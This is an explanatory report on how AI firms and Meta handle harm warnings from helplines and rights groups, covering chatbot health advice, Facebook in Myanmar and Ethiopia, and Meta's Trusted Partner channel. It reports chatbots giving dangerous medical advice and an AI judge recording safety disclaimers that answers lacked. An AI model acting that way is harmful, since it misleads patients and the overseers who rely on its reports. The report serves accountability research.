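# How AI Developers Receive and Act on Harm Warnings from Local Civil Society

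## What a harm warning is and the steps it passes through

A harm warning is a message from someone outside a company telling it that its product is causing harm or is about to. Warnings about chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come from local civil society, meaning non-governmental groups rooted in the affected place or community, such as helplines, rights groups, fact-checkers and community media. Researchers, journalists and relatives also send warnings. A few senders have a reserved route. Meta runs a priority channel for organisations it has picked, and EU law gives some groups trusted flagger status. Other senders have to find an address or a form.

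The company that receives the warning may not have built the AI. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, calls the company that builds a model the *developer* and the company that puts it into an application for users the *deployer*. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A start-up that rents or downloads someone else's model is only a deployer, and a warning about its chatbot may concern a fault the start-up did not create and cannot fully fix.

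### What the senders know

A company can search its logs, count its users and look up which version of a model gave an answer, but it rarely learns what the user did next. A helpline learns this because the user calls it.

Helplines and health groups also know how people ask questions. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a project to test health chatbots in India, researchers interviewed civil society organisations, which said that users, particularly women, may find it easier to put sensitive questions to a chatbot than to their families. The organisations wanted chatbots that can handle dialects and direct people to nearby care. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from building a chatbot in India, where the questions users sent were short, left out symptoms and mixed languages.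 A developer that tests its model only on clear, complete questions in one language will not find out how it handles questions like these.

Rights groups and language workers know how a piece of advice could affect a particular person. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a 2025 test in which eight linguists made 655 evaluations of chatbot answers to refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. A reviewer with perfect Farsi could miss the danger without some knowledge of why the person left Iran. The linguists' evaluations and the 120 prompts they used are public as Mozilla Data Collective's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)*, so a developer can rerun the questions instead of relying on a single screenshot.

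Researchers can ask several models the same question many times and report a failure rate. Journalists can consult specialists and publish what they find, which makes a warning harder to ignore. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reported that Google had removed some of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, after a Guardian investigation found false health information in them. Relatives may have the user's phone, and with it the only copy of the conversation outside the company. They also knew the user before the conversation began.

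None of these senders can count how many people a problem has affected. A helpline that receives two worrying calls cannot tell whether two people or twenty thousand got the same answer. The company can find out, so it has a good reason to look even when a warning contains little evidence.

### The five steps, with an invented example

A warning that works passes through intake, triage, decision, fix and reply. The following case, which is invented, goes through all five.

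A maternal health helpline in Durban, South Africa, receives two calls in one week from women in late pregnancy who have severe headaches and blurred vision. Both had first asked a pregnancy app's chatbot, in Zulu, and got advice to rest, drink water and try a herbal tea. The nurse on duty recognises possible pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy that can kill mother and child without prompt treatment. She sends both women to hospital and writes to the company behind the app, which has few staff who read Zulu.

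Tests have produced answers like this. Linguists at Respond Crisis Translation examined answers given to a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor because they lacked legal status. Every run in a language other than English returned a list of herbal remedies. In English, Google's Gemini sometimes refused to give the list and urged professional care, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

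That test took place in 2025, and results for newer models are mixed. *HealMed* (2026), a nine-language medical test reviewed by physicians and other medical experts, covered 14 models. The five proprietary models scored only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in better-resourced languages. Open and medically specialised models did far worse, lowering the average for Zulu to 28.9 points below English. So suppose the invented app runs on a freely downloadable model, as a small company's product well might.

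Intake is the channel and procedure by which the company receives the warning. A warning can fail at this step before anyone reads it. The nurse has no account, and the button for reporting a bad answer is inside the conversation on the callers' phones. The web form is in English. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) notes that reporting systems for online content typically make users choose from preset categories, and a list written for spam and abuse may have no category for dangerous advice to a third person. The nurse picks "other", and her message goes into the same queue as billing questions.

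At triage, staff sort warnings by urgency, severity and credibility to decide who looks at them and when. This warning clearly needs urgent attention, since a woman could die this week. But the employee who opens the message cannot read the language in the screenshot, so he types the question into the app in English. The app correctly tells the user to go to hospital, and he closes the case because he could not reproduce the fault.

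Using another AI model to do the sorting does not solve this problem. In the refugee test, a Gemini-based judge scored the same answers that the linguists had scored. It found 159 disparities in tone and empathy, compared with the linguists' 241, and never marked any judgment as unsure. In several instances, it recorded a safety disclaimer that the answer did not contain.

If the message reaches someone with the authority to change the product, that person has to decide whether the answer is a fault, how bad it is and what to do. They may decide wrongly because two complaints seem few against many thousands of untroubled users, or because the app's terms tell users not to rely on it for medical advice. Those terms may well matter in court, but they don't protect the next woman who asks about a headache.

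Microsoft's *Mitigate potential harms*, a training page for people who build AI applications, lists four layers where a fix can be made: the model, the safety system around it, the system message and grounding (the standing instructions and reference material that the model receives), and the user experience. The app company could retrain the model on better Zulu examples, filter answers about pregnancy, add an instruction to send pregnant users with certain symptoms to a clinic, or show a warning with the helpline's number.

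Any of these fixes can miss some cases. After the Guardian's investigation, Google took down the summaries for particular searches about liver tests, but slightly reworded searches could still bring summaries up, according to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. A filter may also behave differently in the language of the warning. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai study, ran three automatic filters over English and Farsi answers, with the same rules written in each language. Changing only the language of the rules moved one filter's score for the same answer by two points or more on a five-step scale in 36 to 53 percent of cases. Another filter's scores hardly changed, though the study suggests that it may have been lenient throughout. Because the language can matter this much, someone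 has to test the Durban fix in Zulu if it is a filter.

The nurse could do that, which is one reason the reply matters. If she hears nothing, or gets an automatic thank-you, she cannot tell her callers whether the app is safe to use, and the company loses a tester it would struggle to hire. Public replies from large companies have sometimes contained little information. Google's spokesperson declined to comment on individual removals. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that a man in the United States fell ill after he consulted ChatGPT and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and that OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to terms under which its services are not for diagnosis or treatment. Both spokespeople were answering reporters, so their replies do not show what either company told anyone who wrote in directly.

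### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to handle than a post

The chatbot's herbal tea advice has no public address, so the nurse could not send a link to it as she could have with a Facebook post. A moderator would have opened the post, seen the same text she saw, and deleted it or left it up. But deleting the two conversations would not stop the chatbot from giving the same advice again.

Outsiders cannot watch for the problem either, because the conversation is private. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observed that researchers can see some of the harm on social media because much of it is public, but are "completely in the dark" about generative AI. They asked AI companies to publish regular counts of harmful outputs.

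The bromide case shows that even a treating doctor may have little evidence of what a chatbot told a patient. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the 60-year-old patient spent three weeks in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors had no access to the conversation and accepted that they would never know for certain what ChatGPT had told him. They asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, and its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. That makes the patient's account more credible, but it is only a reconstruction of the original conversation.

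Reconstruction is difficult because a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 45 real descriptions of symptoms to 22 ChatGPT models, ten times each, and asked whether the person needed emergency care, ordinary care or no care. One model, o4-mini-high, was right on some tries and wrong on others in 20 of the 45 cases. The later GPT-5.2 was more consistent, and GPT-4.5-preview was either right on all ten tries or wrong on all ten in every case. A consistent model isn't necessarily safe, but a company can confirm a warning quickly if the model gives the wrong answer every time.

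Whether a model refuses a request can also vary from one run to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, while changing the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how much chance enters the output). For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the outcome switched at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. The requests came from standard safety tests rather than from patients, and larger models may do better.

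Suppose the app gives the dangerous answer one time in ten, and each try is independent of the others. An employee who tests the question once during triage, even in Zulu, has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. After ten tries, the chance of having seen only good answers is still about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power). Getting it below 5 percent takes 29 tries. A company's statement that it could not reproduce the problem therefore means little unless it also says how many times it tried, in which language and with which settings.

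Delay also makes a warning harder to check, because companies keep changing their models. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to 12 medical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini's answers changed in seven scenarios, Copilot's in five and ChatGPT's in four, some for the better and some for the worse. An employee who opens the helpline's message two months late may be testing a different model from the one the helpline used.

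Unlike removing a post, repairing a chatbot can protect every later user at once, but it takes more work, which may fall to several firms. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that produces hate speech. Stopping it may take new safety filters in the application, further training of the underlying model and a clean-up of the training data, and each job can belong to a different company. BSR is a consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

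In Durban, the app company can change its instructions and filters today, but it may not have the skill to retrain the model. The developer released the model for anyone to download, does not run the app, and cannot change the app's copy of the model. Partnership on AI (2024), a nonprofit, points out that later developers can retrain openly released models and bypass their safeguards, so the original developer may not be at fault. Wisniak describes the same uncertainty about which company must correct errors when a social media platform uses another firm's language model to moderate posts.

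BSR says a single point of contact should coordinate the remedy and keep the affected people informed, so that the firms cannot keep blaming one another. For the nurse, that contact would naturally be the app company, the only firm whose name she knows. But BSR also finds that the firms closest to the users, which are best placed to spot a harm, often lack the money and expertise to deal with it.

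### Eight criteria for a complaint channel

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights can be used to judge how companies treat such warnings. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011, according to Shift's *About This Interactive Version*. They are not a treaty and do not by themselves bind companies. Under Principle 29, businesses should set up or join a complaint mechanism that people they may harm can use directly. A complaint need not allege a human rights abuse, and under the commentary, companies should study patterns in complaints for signs of a wider problem. Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective mechanism.

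| Criterion | In a phrase | For the invented helpline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | Users can trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | The product team does not get to bury the complaint |
| Accessible | Users know of it and get help with barriers | The nurse can find it and write in Zulu |
| Predictable | A known procedure, with an indicative time for each stage | She knows when to expect an answer |
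| Equitable | Users can get the information and advice they need to take part fairly | She learns which model gave the answer |
| Transparent | Users hear about progress, and the public about performance | She gets updates, and the company publishes figures |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes accord with human rights | The outcome protects her callers' health |
| A source of continuous learning | Lessons from complaints prevent later harm | The company checks other symptoms and languages |
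| Based on engagement and dialogue | Users have a say in the design, and talks settle complaints | Helplines help to design the channel |

The criteria do not fit this case perfectly. They are written for an aggrieved person who seeks a remedy, while the nurse has lost nothing herself and wants the answer changed before a third woman reads it. They also set no deadline, so an indicative time frame of six weeks would count as predictable even though it is too slow to help with pre-eclampsia.

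At the decision step, however, under the United Nations commentary, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of complaints and also decide their outcome alone. It should seek an agreed solution and, if a ruling is needed, leave that to an independent third party. The app company in the example does neither. It alone decides whether the answer was a fault, and the nurse has nobody else to ask.

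## Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Civil society groups in Myanmar knew senior people at Facebook, unlike the invented nurse in Durban. From about 2013, they and others warned the company that its users were spreading hatred of the country's Muslims, above all the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. In October 2021, Facebook's parent company, which renamed itself Meta that month, received warnings about posts that accused an Ethiopian professor of helping in massacres, and on 3 November gunmen shot him.

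A warning can fail in three ways that look the same to its sender. If it never reaches anyone able to act, the company needs a better channel. If someone able to act reads it but doesn't understand it, the company needs staff who know the language and the politics. If that person understands it but gives it low priority, the company needs managers who rank the country higher.

### Early warnings in Myanmar

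Facebook received the first known warnings in person. Reuters reported in August 2018 that Aela Callan, a documentary maker, had met a Facebook vice-president in November 2013 to discuss hate speech in Myanmar. In May 2015 David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, gave a talk at the company's California headquarters. He compared the danger to radio's role in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters also reported that only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese.

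Local groups kept contacting Facebook. In an open letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dated 5 April 2018, Myanmar civil society organizations (2018) wrote that the problems had been widespread for more than four years. They had sent Facebook urgent cases and briefed its staff when they visited Myanmar, but had dealt almost entirely with the policy team. They wanted to meet the engineers and data analysts, who could presumably trace the original sender of a message or find every copy of a post that a moderator had removed. Facebook did not answer their offers to help design such fixes.

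Facebook still had no permanent office or staff in Myanmar that month, according to The New York Times' *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here’s His Apology*. Zuckerberg wrote that the company had added "dozens more" Burmese-language reviewers. Jes Petersen, Phandeeyar's chief executive, calculated that Facebook would need about 800 to match its ratio of moderators to users in Germany, which has a strict hate speech law and where the company had about 1,200 moderators. The groups did not know how many Burmese speakers Facebook employed, so they asked the company for the number.

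Facebook's reviewers did not always make sound decisions. BusinessLIVE's *Myanmar activists get Mark Zuckerberg’s attention in fight against Facebook hate speech* (2018) described a post that targeted a reporter. Facebook at first found that the post did not violate its rules. By the time Facebook took it down, users had shared it thousands of times.

### The chain messages of September 2017

Two weeks into the army's campaign, a pair of chain letters spread across Myanmar on Messenger, Facebook's private chat service. One told Buddhists that Muslims would attack them on 11 September, and the other told Muslims to expect violence from Buddhist nationalists that day, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Groups in Myanmar fire back at Zuckerberg* recounts.

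The groups emailed Facebook about the chain letters on Saturday 9 September, three days after the letters began circulating. Messenger in Myanmar had no button for reporting a message, and the groups knew of no Burmese-speaking employee whom monitors could call. The matter reached Zuckerberg more than four days after the chain began. The messages led to at least three violent incidents, none of which involved bloodshed.

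In an interview with Vox in early April 2018, Zuckerberg told the story as a success. He recalled getting a call on a Saturday morning about messages stirring up violence and credited Facebook's systems with detecting them. The groups that had sent the email replied with the open letter. "We believe your system, in this case, was us," they wrote, adding that they had been far from systematic. They had succeeded because one of them spoke English confidently and knew whom to write to.

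BusinessLIVE reported that Facebook took three days to act after the groups raised the alarm, but according to the letter, those three days passed before the email. If the issue took a little over four days to reach Zuckerberg, only about a day of that came after the email. Most of the delay came earlier, while people were receiving the messages and had no way to report them. Esther Htusan, a journalist, later testified to Canada's parliament that Facebook had ignored the report, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But the groups themselves thought that their personal connection had got the issue dealt with, though too slowly.

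Seven months after the groups' email, Facebook had still not told them what it had found or changed, and it had not answered many of the points they raised at a briefing in December 2017. It responded to the open letter within days, apologising for Zuckerberg's failure to make clear that civil society groups had reported the messages first. Zuckerberg also wrote to five of the activists by name. He promised a Messenger reporting tool that would be easier to find and said a product team was now working on Myanmar. The groups wrote back asking how many accounts Facebook had removed and how long it took, on average, to answer a report. Victoire Rio, one of the five, called much of the company's work "cosmetic".

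### What the two 2018 inquiries found

In September 2018 the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate. The mission called the company's response "slow and ineffective", though it said the response had improved in recent months. It also called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts and messages had led to violence.

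Facebook had meanwhile commissioned its own study from BSR, the consultancy that later assessed the generative AI industry. BSR conducted its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) between May and September of that year, using the UN Guiding Principles. Facebook paid for the study, but BSR kept editorial control. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) summarized the assessment for the company, writing that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to divide the country and incite offline violence. "We agree that we can and should do more," he wrote.

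Many news outlets read this as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a legal blog's critique, called the assessment "anodyne" and argued that its findings gave a different picture. BSR's *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) stressed that most people were still learning to judge what they read online, that the rule of law was weak, and that a minority of users wanted to incite violence. All of that was true, and it made the local groups' warnings more urgent. They had been telling Facebook much the same for years.

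By November, the company had made real changes. Facebook (2018) reported that it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of the year. It also said it had removed accounts and pages in August and October and was keeping their data for investigators of human rights violations. The number of removals doesn't measure how much similar content remained or how quickly Facebook now responded to the groups.

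The argument has since moved on to redress. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), mainly about Ethiopia, repeats its earlier finding that Facebook's algorithms contributed substantially to the 2017 atrocities in Myanmar. Amnesty had put this finding to Meta in June 2022, and Meta did not respond to it specifically. In *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* (July 2026), the British legal campaign group Foxglove still accused Meta of a central role in inciting violence in Myanmar.

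For the chain messages, the best explanation is that people had no reliable way to warn Facebook. Ordinary users had no button for reporting the messages, and the email worked only because of who sent it. That doesn't explain the longer record, since a vice-president heard about the problem in 2013 and an audience at headquarters heard about it in 2015. Some reviewers clearly misjudged posts, but many such errors were to be expected when Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing them. Facebook showed in Germany that it could hire moderators by the hundred when a law made it pay attention. The most likely reason so little changed before 2018 is therefore that Facebook gave Myanmar low priority. This is an inference from staffing and unanswered offers, not from a record of any manager reading a warning and deciding that Myanmar could wait.

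### The posts about Meareg Amare

Such records are available for Ethiopia because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked a large set of internal documents in 2021. The dates of the warnings are also better documented.

In 2019 a rights group, the Centre for Advancement of Rights and Democracy, arranged for 20 Ethiopian activists to meet Facebook's East Africa team. The group's director told Amnesty that the activists complained about the hateful content Facebook was showing them. An official replied that the algorithm shows people what they interact with, so users in effect determine what they see. A Tigrayan activist who also met the team that year said he wept as he told them that Ethiopia was heading for war. In December David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, visited Ethiopia and urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for civil society to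 report the most worrying content.

Digital rights groups followed with an open letter in July 2020, asking Facebook to stop its algorithms from amplifying incitement, temporarily change its sharing functions and assess its effect on human rights in Ethiopia. Facebook replied in October that it had deployed "multiple interventions". About three weeks later, war broke out between the federal government and the forces of Tigray, a northern region. By some estimates, the war killed up to 600,000 civilians.

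Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, taught chemistry at Bahir Dar University in the neighbouring Amhara region. Amnesty's report gives most of the dates in his case.

| 2021 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 October | "BDU Staff", an anonymous page with over 50,000 followers, posts his photograph and writes that he is hiding at the university after carrying out "abuses" |
| 10 October | A second post names his neighbourhood and accuses him of helping in massacres and stealing huge sums |
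| From 14 October | His son Abrham repeatedly reports the posts through Facebook's reporting tool |
| During October | Local organisations in Meta's trusted partner program raise the posts through their reserved channel and in two Zoom meetings; Meta agrees only to monitor them |
| 3 November | Gunmen follow Meareg home from work and shoot him |
| 9 November | Meta publishes a blog post about its work to protect people in Ethiopia |
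| 11 November | Abrham receives a reply to his reports |

Some commenters on the posts asked why anyone was wasting time writing on Facebook instead of going to Meareg's house. Abrham told Amnesty that he knew the posts were a death sentence. He told Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*, that Facebook replied eight days after the killing that the posts did violate its standards.

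### Why the Ethiopian warnings failed

Abrham's reports went into a queue that very few people could read. Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, had about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, a country of 117 million people, and they covered three of its 85 languages. Moderators who later sued said managers expected them to deal with each item in 50 to 55 seconds. One of them told Amnesty that when the team spotted a new term of incitement, the report went through quality analysts to specialists in Ireland, and an answer could take months. Outsiders cannot tell whether nobody opened Abrham's reports for four weeks or someone opened them and passed over them.

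The partners' warning was different because people at Meta discussed it with them. Amnesty takes this account from Business Insider's interviews with anonymous partners, so it rests on one side's memory of the meetings. One partner recalled asking whether it would be better to take down posts that could hurt people than to leave them up, and the staff replying that they were not "arbiters of the truth". If this account is right, the staff treated a question about danger as one about accuracy. They could have removed Meareg's photograph and the name of his neighbourhood without deciding whether he had stolen anything.

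Facebook seems to have failed to understand the warning, but an employee may instead have understood the danger and left the posts up because removal required more certainty or because nobody senior was pressing for it. This second explanation is plausible because Facebook's later reply to Abrham confirms that its existing rules already covered the posts, and slow answers to Ethiopian partners were a common complaint. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct, though Meta's records of the two meetings might.

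There is more evidence about the company's priorities. Amnesty cites internal documents from 2020 in which staff acknowledged that they could not moderate Amharic, Ethiopia's federal working language, well enough, and that language barriers kept Ethiopians from reporting posts. In 2021 staff rated Ethiopia at "dire" risk of violence and scored their own capacity to respond to inciting content there at zero out of three. So some people inside the company understood the general danger well before October.

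A document from April 2020 discusses what staff called soft actions, which are steps short of deleting a post, such as showing it to fewer people. According to the document, Zuckerberg did not want to apply them broadly and would not launch them if they materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", the company's measure of comments, reactions and shares, which it used to rank posts. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) cites the document as evidence that Facebook preferred soft actions to removing posts. Amnesty instead concludes that Zuckerberg held back the soft actions themselves, which fits the quoted words better. However, the document also lists Ethiopia for temporary experiments, and it predates the posts about Meareg by 18 months. It is good evidence of Facebook's priorities, but it is not evidence about the decision to monitor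 these particular posts.

Meta disputes that it neglected Ethiopia. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta sued for £2bn over Ethiopia hate speech revealed by Bureau* (2022), when Abrham and others sued in December 2022, the company said that feedback from local civil society guided its safety work in Ethiopia and that it employed people with local knowledge. It referred to the blog post of 9 November 2021 for details. It has also called Ethiopia a high priority even though fewer than one in ten Ethiopians use Facebook. In September 2023 it wrote to Amnesty that it could now review content in four Ethiopian languages, had invested more in automatic detection in 2021 and had hired more Ethiopians. It disagreed with the report's findings but declined to discuss them because of the lawsuit.

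Amnesty is not neutral either. It has joined the lawsuit as an interested party, and one of the people suing, Fisseha Tekle, worked for it when it published the report, though he sued in a personal capacity. But its strongest evidence, the zero out of three, came from Meta's staff. A UN-appointed commission on Ethiopia also found indications in 2023 that Facebook had been too slow to respond, had too few staff and covered too few languages.

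The best explanation for the state of Facebook's system for receiving warnings is that the company gave it low priority. This would also explain why Abrham's reports waited in an understaffed queue, where a message can arrive without anyone reading it. The partners did reach someone, but the evidence doesn't settle whether Facebook misunderstood their warnings or gave them low priority.

### Whether acting would have prevented the violence

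Facebook had 20 days between Abrham's first report and the killing. If it had removed the posts on 14 October, fewer people would have seen Meareg's face and neighbourhood beside a call to hurry. His widow noticed that previously friendly neighbours began to avoid the couple after the posts circulated. The police told her that the attackers had called him "junta", as commenters had. Abrham told Goldberg that the killers quoted what they had seen on Facebook to defend their cruelty.

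But "junta" was a common insult for Tigrayans during the war, so the word alone does not show that the gunmen had read the page. The posts had been up for five days before Abrham's first report, and people could have copied them. Meareg was also well known in Bahir Dar, and the men followed him from his workplace. Prompt removal would probably have lowered the risk to him. This evidence does not show that it would have saved his life, although Abrham firmly believes it would have.

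Broader measures might have done more than deleting individual posts. In 2019 a Facebook employee tested a limit on how far users could reshare a post, and reported that it reduced several kinds of harm, including the spread of messages calling for violence. The limit also lowered Facebook's measure of social interactions. Meta announced a similar limit for Ethiopia in a November 2021 blog post, a year into the war. But the experiment counted messages, and nobody has shown how many attacks such a limit would prevent.

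The chain messages in Myanmar caused little physical harm even though Facebook acted late, which the groups credited to the communities themselves and local peacebuilders. An earlier response might still have prevented some of the three violent incidents and a good deal of fear. Whether it could have affected the army's campaign is harder to judge, because soldiers acting under orders could burn villages without being incited on Facebook, and they had already started by September 2017. The warnings of 2013 to 2015 could, if anything, have changed the years of public hatred that preceded the campaign. In 2023 the UN commission on Ethiopia asked for further independent investigation of how far online hate had led to violence there, much as the mission on Myanmar had done in 2018.

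### The case in Nairobi

Abrham, Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan civil society organisation, filed their petition in Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. False posts had also targeted Tekle, who says he cannot safely return to Ethiopia. The petitioners want the court to order Meta to stop recommending violent content, hire enough moderators in the relevant languages, apologise, and pay about $1.6 billion into a fund for victims.

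Meta argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply to harm in Ethiopia, that it has no employees in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in an American court. On 3 April 2025, Justice Mugambi rejected Meta's application to strike out the petition. Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) explains that he found that alleged violations of fundamental rights fell within the court's jurisdiction and that a trial would have to settle the disputed facts about Meta's links to Kenya. He referred the case to a bench of at least three judges. According to the Katiba Institute's summary, the questions before them include how far social media platforms should answer for human rights violations that result from their use of AI, and whether the platforms deliberately treat some regions worse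 than others through their algorithms.

The ruling did not decide whether Meta mishandled the reports or contributed to Meareg's death. Meta appealed, and the court heard the appeal in Nairobi in July 2026. In mid-October, Foxglove, which supports Abrham, was still expecting the decision "any day". Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that the same court ruled against Meta in September 2024 in two cases brought by former moderators, but those cases concerned employment.

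The High Court set 12 November 2026 to hear Meta's objections to new evidence that the petitioners want to add. The day before the court set that date, Gathimba reported that the truce that ended the Tigray war had collapsed.

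## Meta's Trusted Partner program

Ethiopian organisations used Meta's Trusted Partner program, a channel his son did not have, to ask the company to take down the posts about Meareg Amare. Civil society groups that Meta admits to the program can report dangerous posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram.

Partners and Meta have given different accounts of how fast the company answers. In 2023, partners described waits of weeks and months. In 2025, Meta published a median response time of about one day, and one of its figures covers a period that partners had complained about.

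### Who can use the channel

Meta had 465 partners in 122 countries in February 2023, according to *Safety at Stake* (2023), Internews' review of the program. Internews, an international nonprofit that supports independent media, is itself a partner. Most countries in the program have only one or two partners, so activists and journalists outside the program often ask a partner to pass on their reports. Meta's *Bringing local context to our global standards* lists Tech4Peace in Iraq and Defy Hate Now in South Sudan among the local partners.

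Meta looks for partners that have monitored social media, want to learn Meta's rules and represent the people most harmed by harmful content. Partners must be nonprofits and free of direct government control, though Meta makes exceptions for countries where such groups can only register as companies. A due diligence team checks each candidate's registration, press coverage and lawsuits, and searches sanctions lists. Meta stopped admitting partners for 18 months, and when it resumed in 2022, it added a code of conduct and a trial period.

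Not everyone at a partner organisation can write to Meta. Partners can report through a tool inside the apps, but it works only with an employee's personal account, and many employees refuse to use theirs because they fear for their privacy or safety. Partners can also send an email, but only from an address Meta has approved, and Meta told Internews that each organisation could have at most six. In 2023, emails from other addresses were not delivered and the sender got no error message, so they could wait months for a reply to a message Meta had never received. At one organisation, the only employee with an approved address left before their successor arrived. The successor learned about the procedure just before an election and had no time to complete the training properly.

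Partners report death and rape threats, incitement, hacked accounts and people impersonating journalists. They also ask Meta to shut down the accounts of activists the police have just arrested, and to restore posts it removed by mistake.

Partners also supply judgements that some of Meta's rules require. Meta calls these rules "escalation only" because it applies them to cases that reach its specialist staff, not in routine moderation. Under the most important one, Meta removes false claims and untraceable rumours if expert partners find them likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. An outsider may see nothing wrong with such a post. One partner told Internews about posts that urged readers to "kiss" a particular person, which people there understood as an instruction to kill. Other posts showed someone's name, car and number plate, with a caption telling readers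 they knew what to do.

Meta does not have to accept a partner's finding, however. It has not told partners how much proof it needs or who decides when its staff and a partner disagree. In one case, a partner reported posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State group, including one with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts broke no rule. It removed them only after the man was murdered and the partner sent it a news article about the killing.

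Meta does not pay partners for their reports. Since 2021 it has made grants to roughly half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East, which it describes as support for the organisations rather than payment for a service. None of the partners in the review had received one when Internews interviewed them. The groups that reported most regularly had monitoring projects funded by donors such as the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the US State Department, the UN Development Programme and the European Commission. Internews concluded that public aid budgets were in effect paying for some of Meta's safety work.

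### The Internews review

Internews had been complaining to Meta about the program since 2019, and in 2021 it proposed a joint review. Meta agreed but pulled out the next year, so Internews went ahead alone. It used formal interviews, surveys and informal conversations to collect the experiences of 24 partners, just over 5 percent of the total. They came from every major region, and all stayed anonymous. Meta keeps its list of partners secret for their safety and declined to tell them about the review, so Internews could approach only the partners it already knew.

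Almost all of the partners had at some point waited more than a month for a reply, and over a third had waited several months. Meta could take one day or eight months to answer seemingly similar reports. On 21 June 2022, Internews itself reported posts that incited violence against LGBT people. Meta replied 232 days later, on 8 February 2023, that the posts broke no rule. Every partner except a Ukrainian group, which had joined after Russia's invasion in 2022, had also sent reports that never got more than an automatic receipt.

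Since the invasion, Ukrainian partners had typically received an answer within 24 to 72 hours. Partners in Ethiopia, who used the same channel to report similar threats and incitement, regularly waited weeks or months. Internews argued that if Meta could answer that quickly for one country at war, it could do so for others by hiring enough people. The review does not estimate how many people that would take, and it lacks the figures needed to do so, which are the number of reports from each country and the number of reviewers who could read them. But the slower answers in Ethiopia are consistent with the low score that Meta's staff gave their own capacity there in 2021.

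Every partner that had used the channel had used it to report something it believed would lead to imminent harm. The program had no separate emergency line, and some partners did not know how to show Meta that a report was urgent. Two had stopped reporting because Meta answered too late or not at all.

Other partners bypassed the channel and wrote directly to Meta employees they knew, on WhatsApp or Signal. Outside Ukraine, these partners had the best results. One group in a high-profile country regularly got problems fixed the same day over Signal. Another had little success until Meta gave its country to a different policy employee, who understood the reports and followed up on them inside the company. When Meta announced layoffs, one partner considered writing to Mark Zuckerberg to ask him not to fire their contact. The groups in Myanmar had also depended on a personal connection in 2017,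 and knowing the right person still made a large difference five years later, even with an official channel in place.

### Meta's answers to Internews

Internews sent Meta a list of questions in June 2022 and received answers after 200 days. According to Meta, a team that works around the clock reads the reports without automation and prioritizes any that might result in imminent harm. Meta said the team also considers whether the country is in crisis or close to an election. If a report is not in English, the team brings in a native speaker, and it can consult misinformation specialists or the people who write Meta's rules.

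Meta said that the channel received about 1,000 escalations a month and that more than 50 people worked on the program, though it did not say how many worked on it full time. It generally expected to deal with a report in one to five days, but complex ones could take longer. It blamed the pandemic for poor service from 2019 to 2021, and partners agreed that the service had improved since then. Meta would not reveal its average response time, the share of reports that got a reply, or whether it had internal targets.

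In May 2023, Meta commented on a draft of the review. It objected that a small sample did not give a full or accurate picture, and noted that it ran other channels, including one for human rights defenders. It also wrote that unclear reports slow the work, a point Internews accepted. Meta said it could not publish more because data protection law prevented it from sharing information about actions against other users. This was a weak defence, because Internews had asked for overall averages, which would not identify any user. Meta also said that it was preparing templates for reports and looking into an error message for emails from unlisted addresses.

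### The police station video from Haiti

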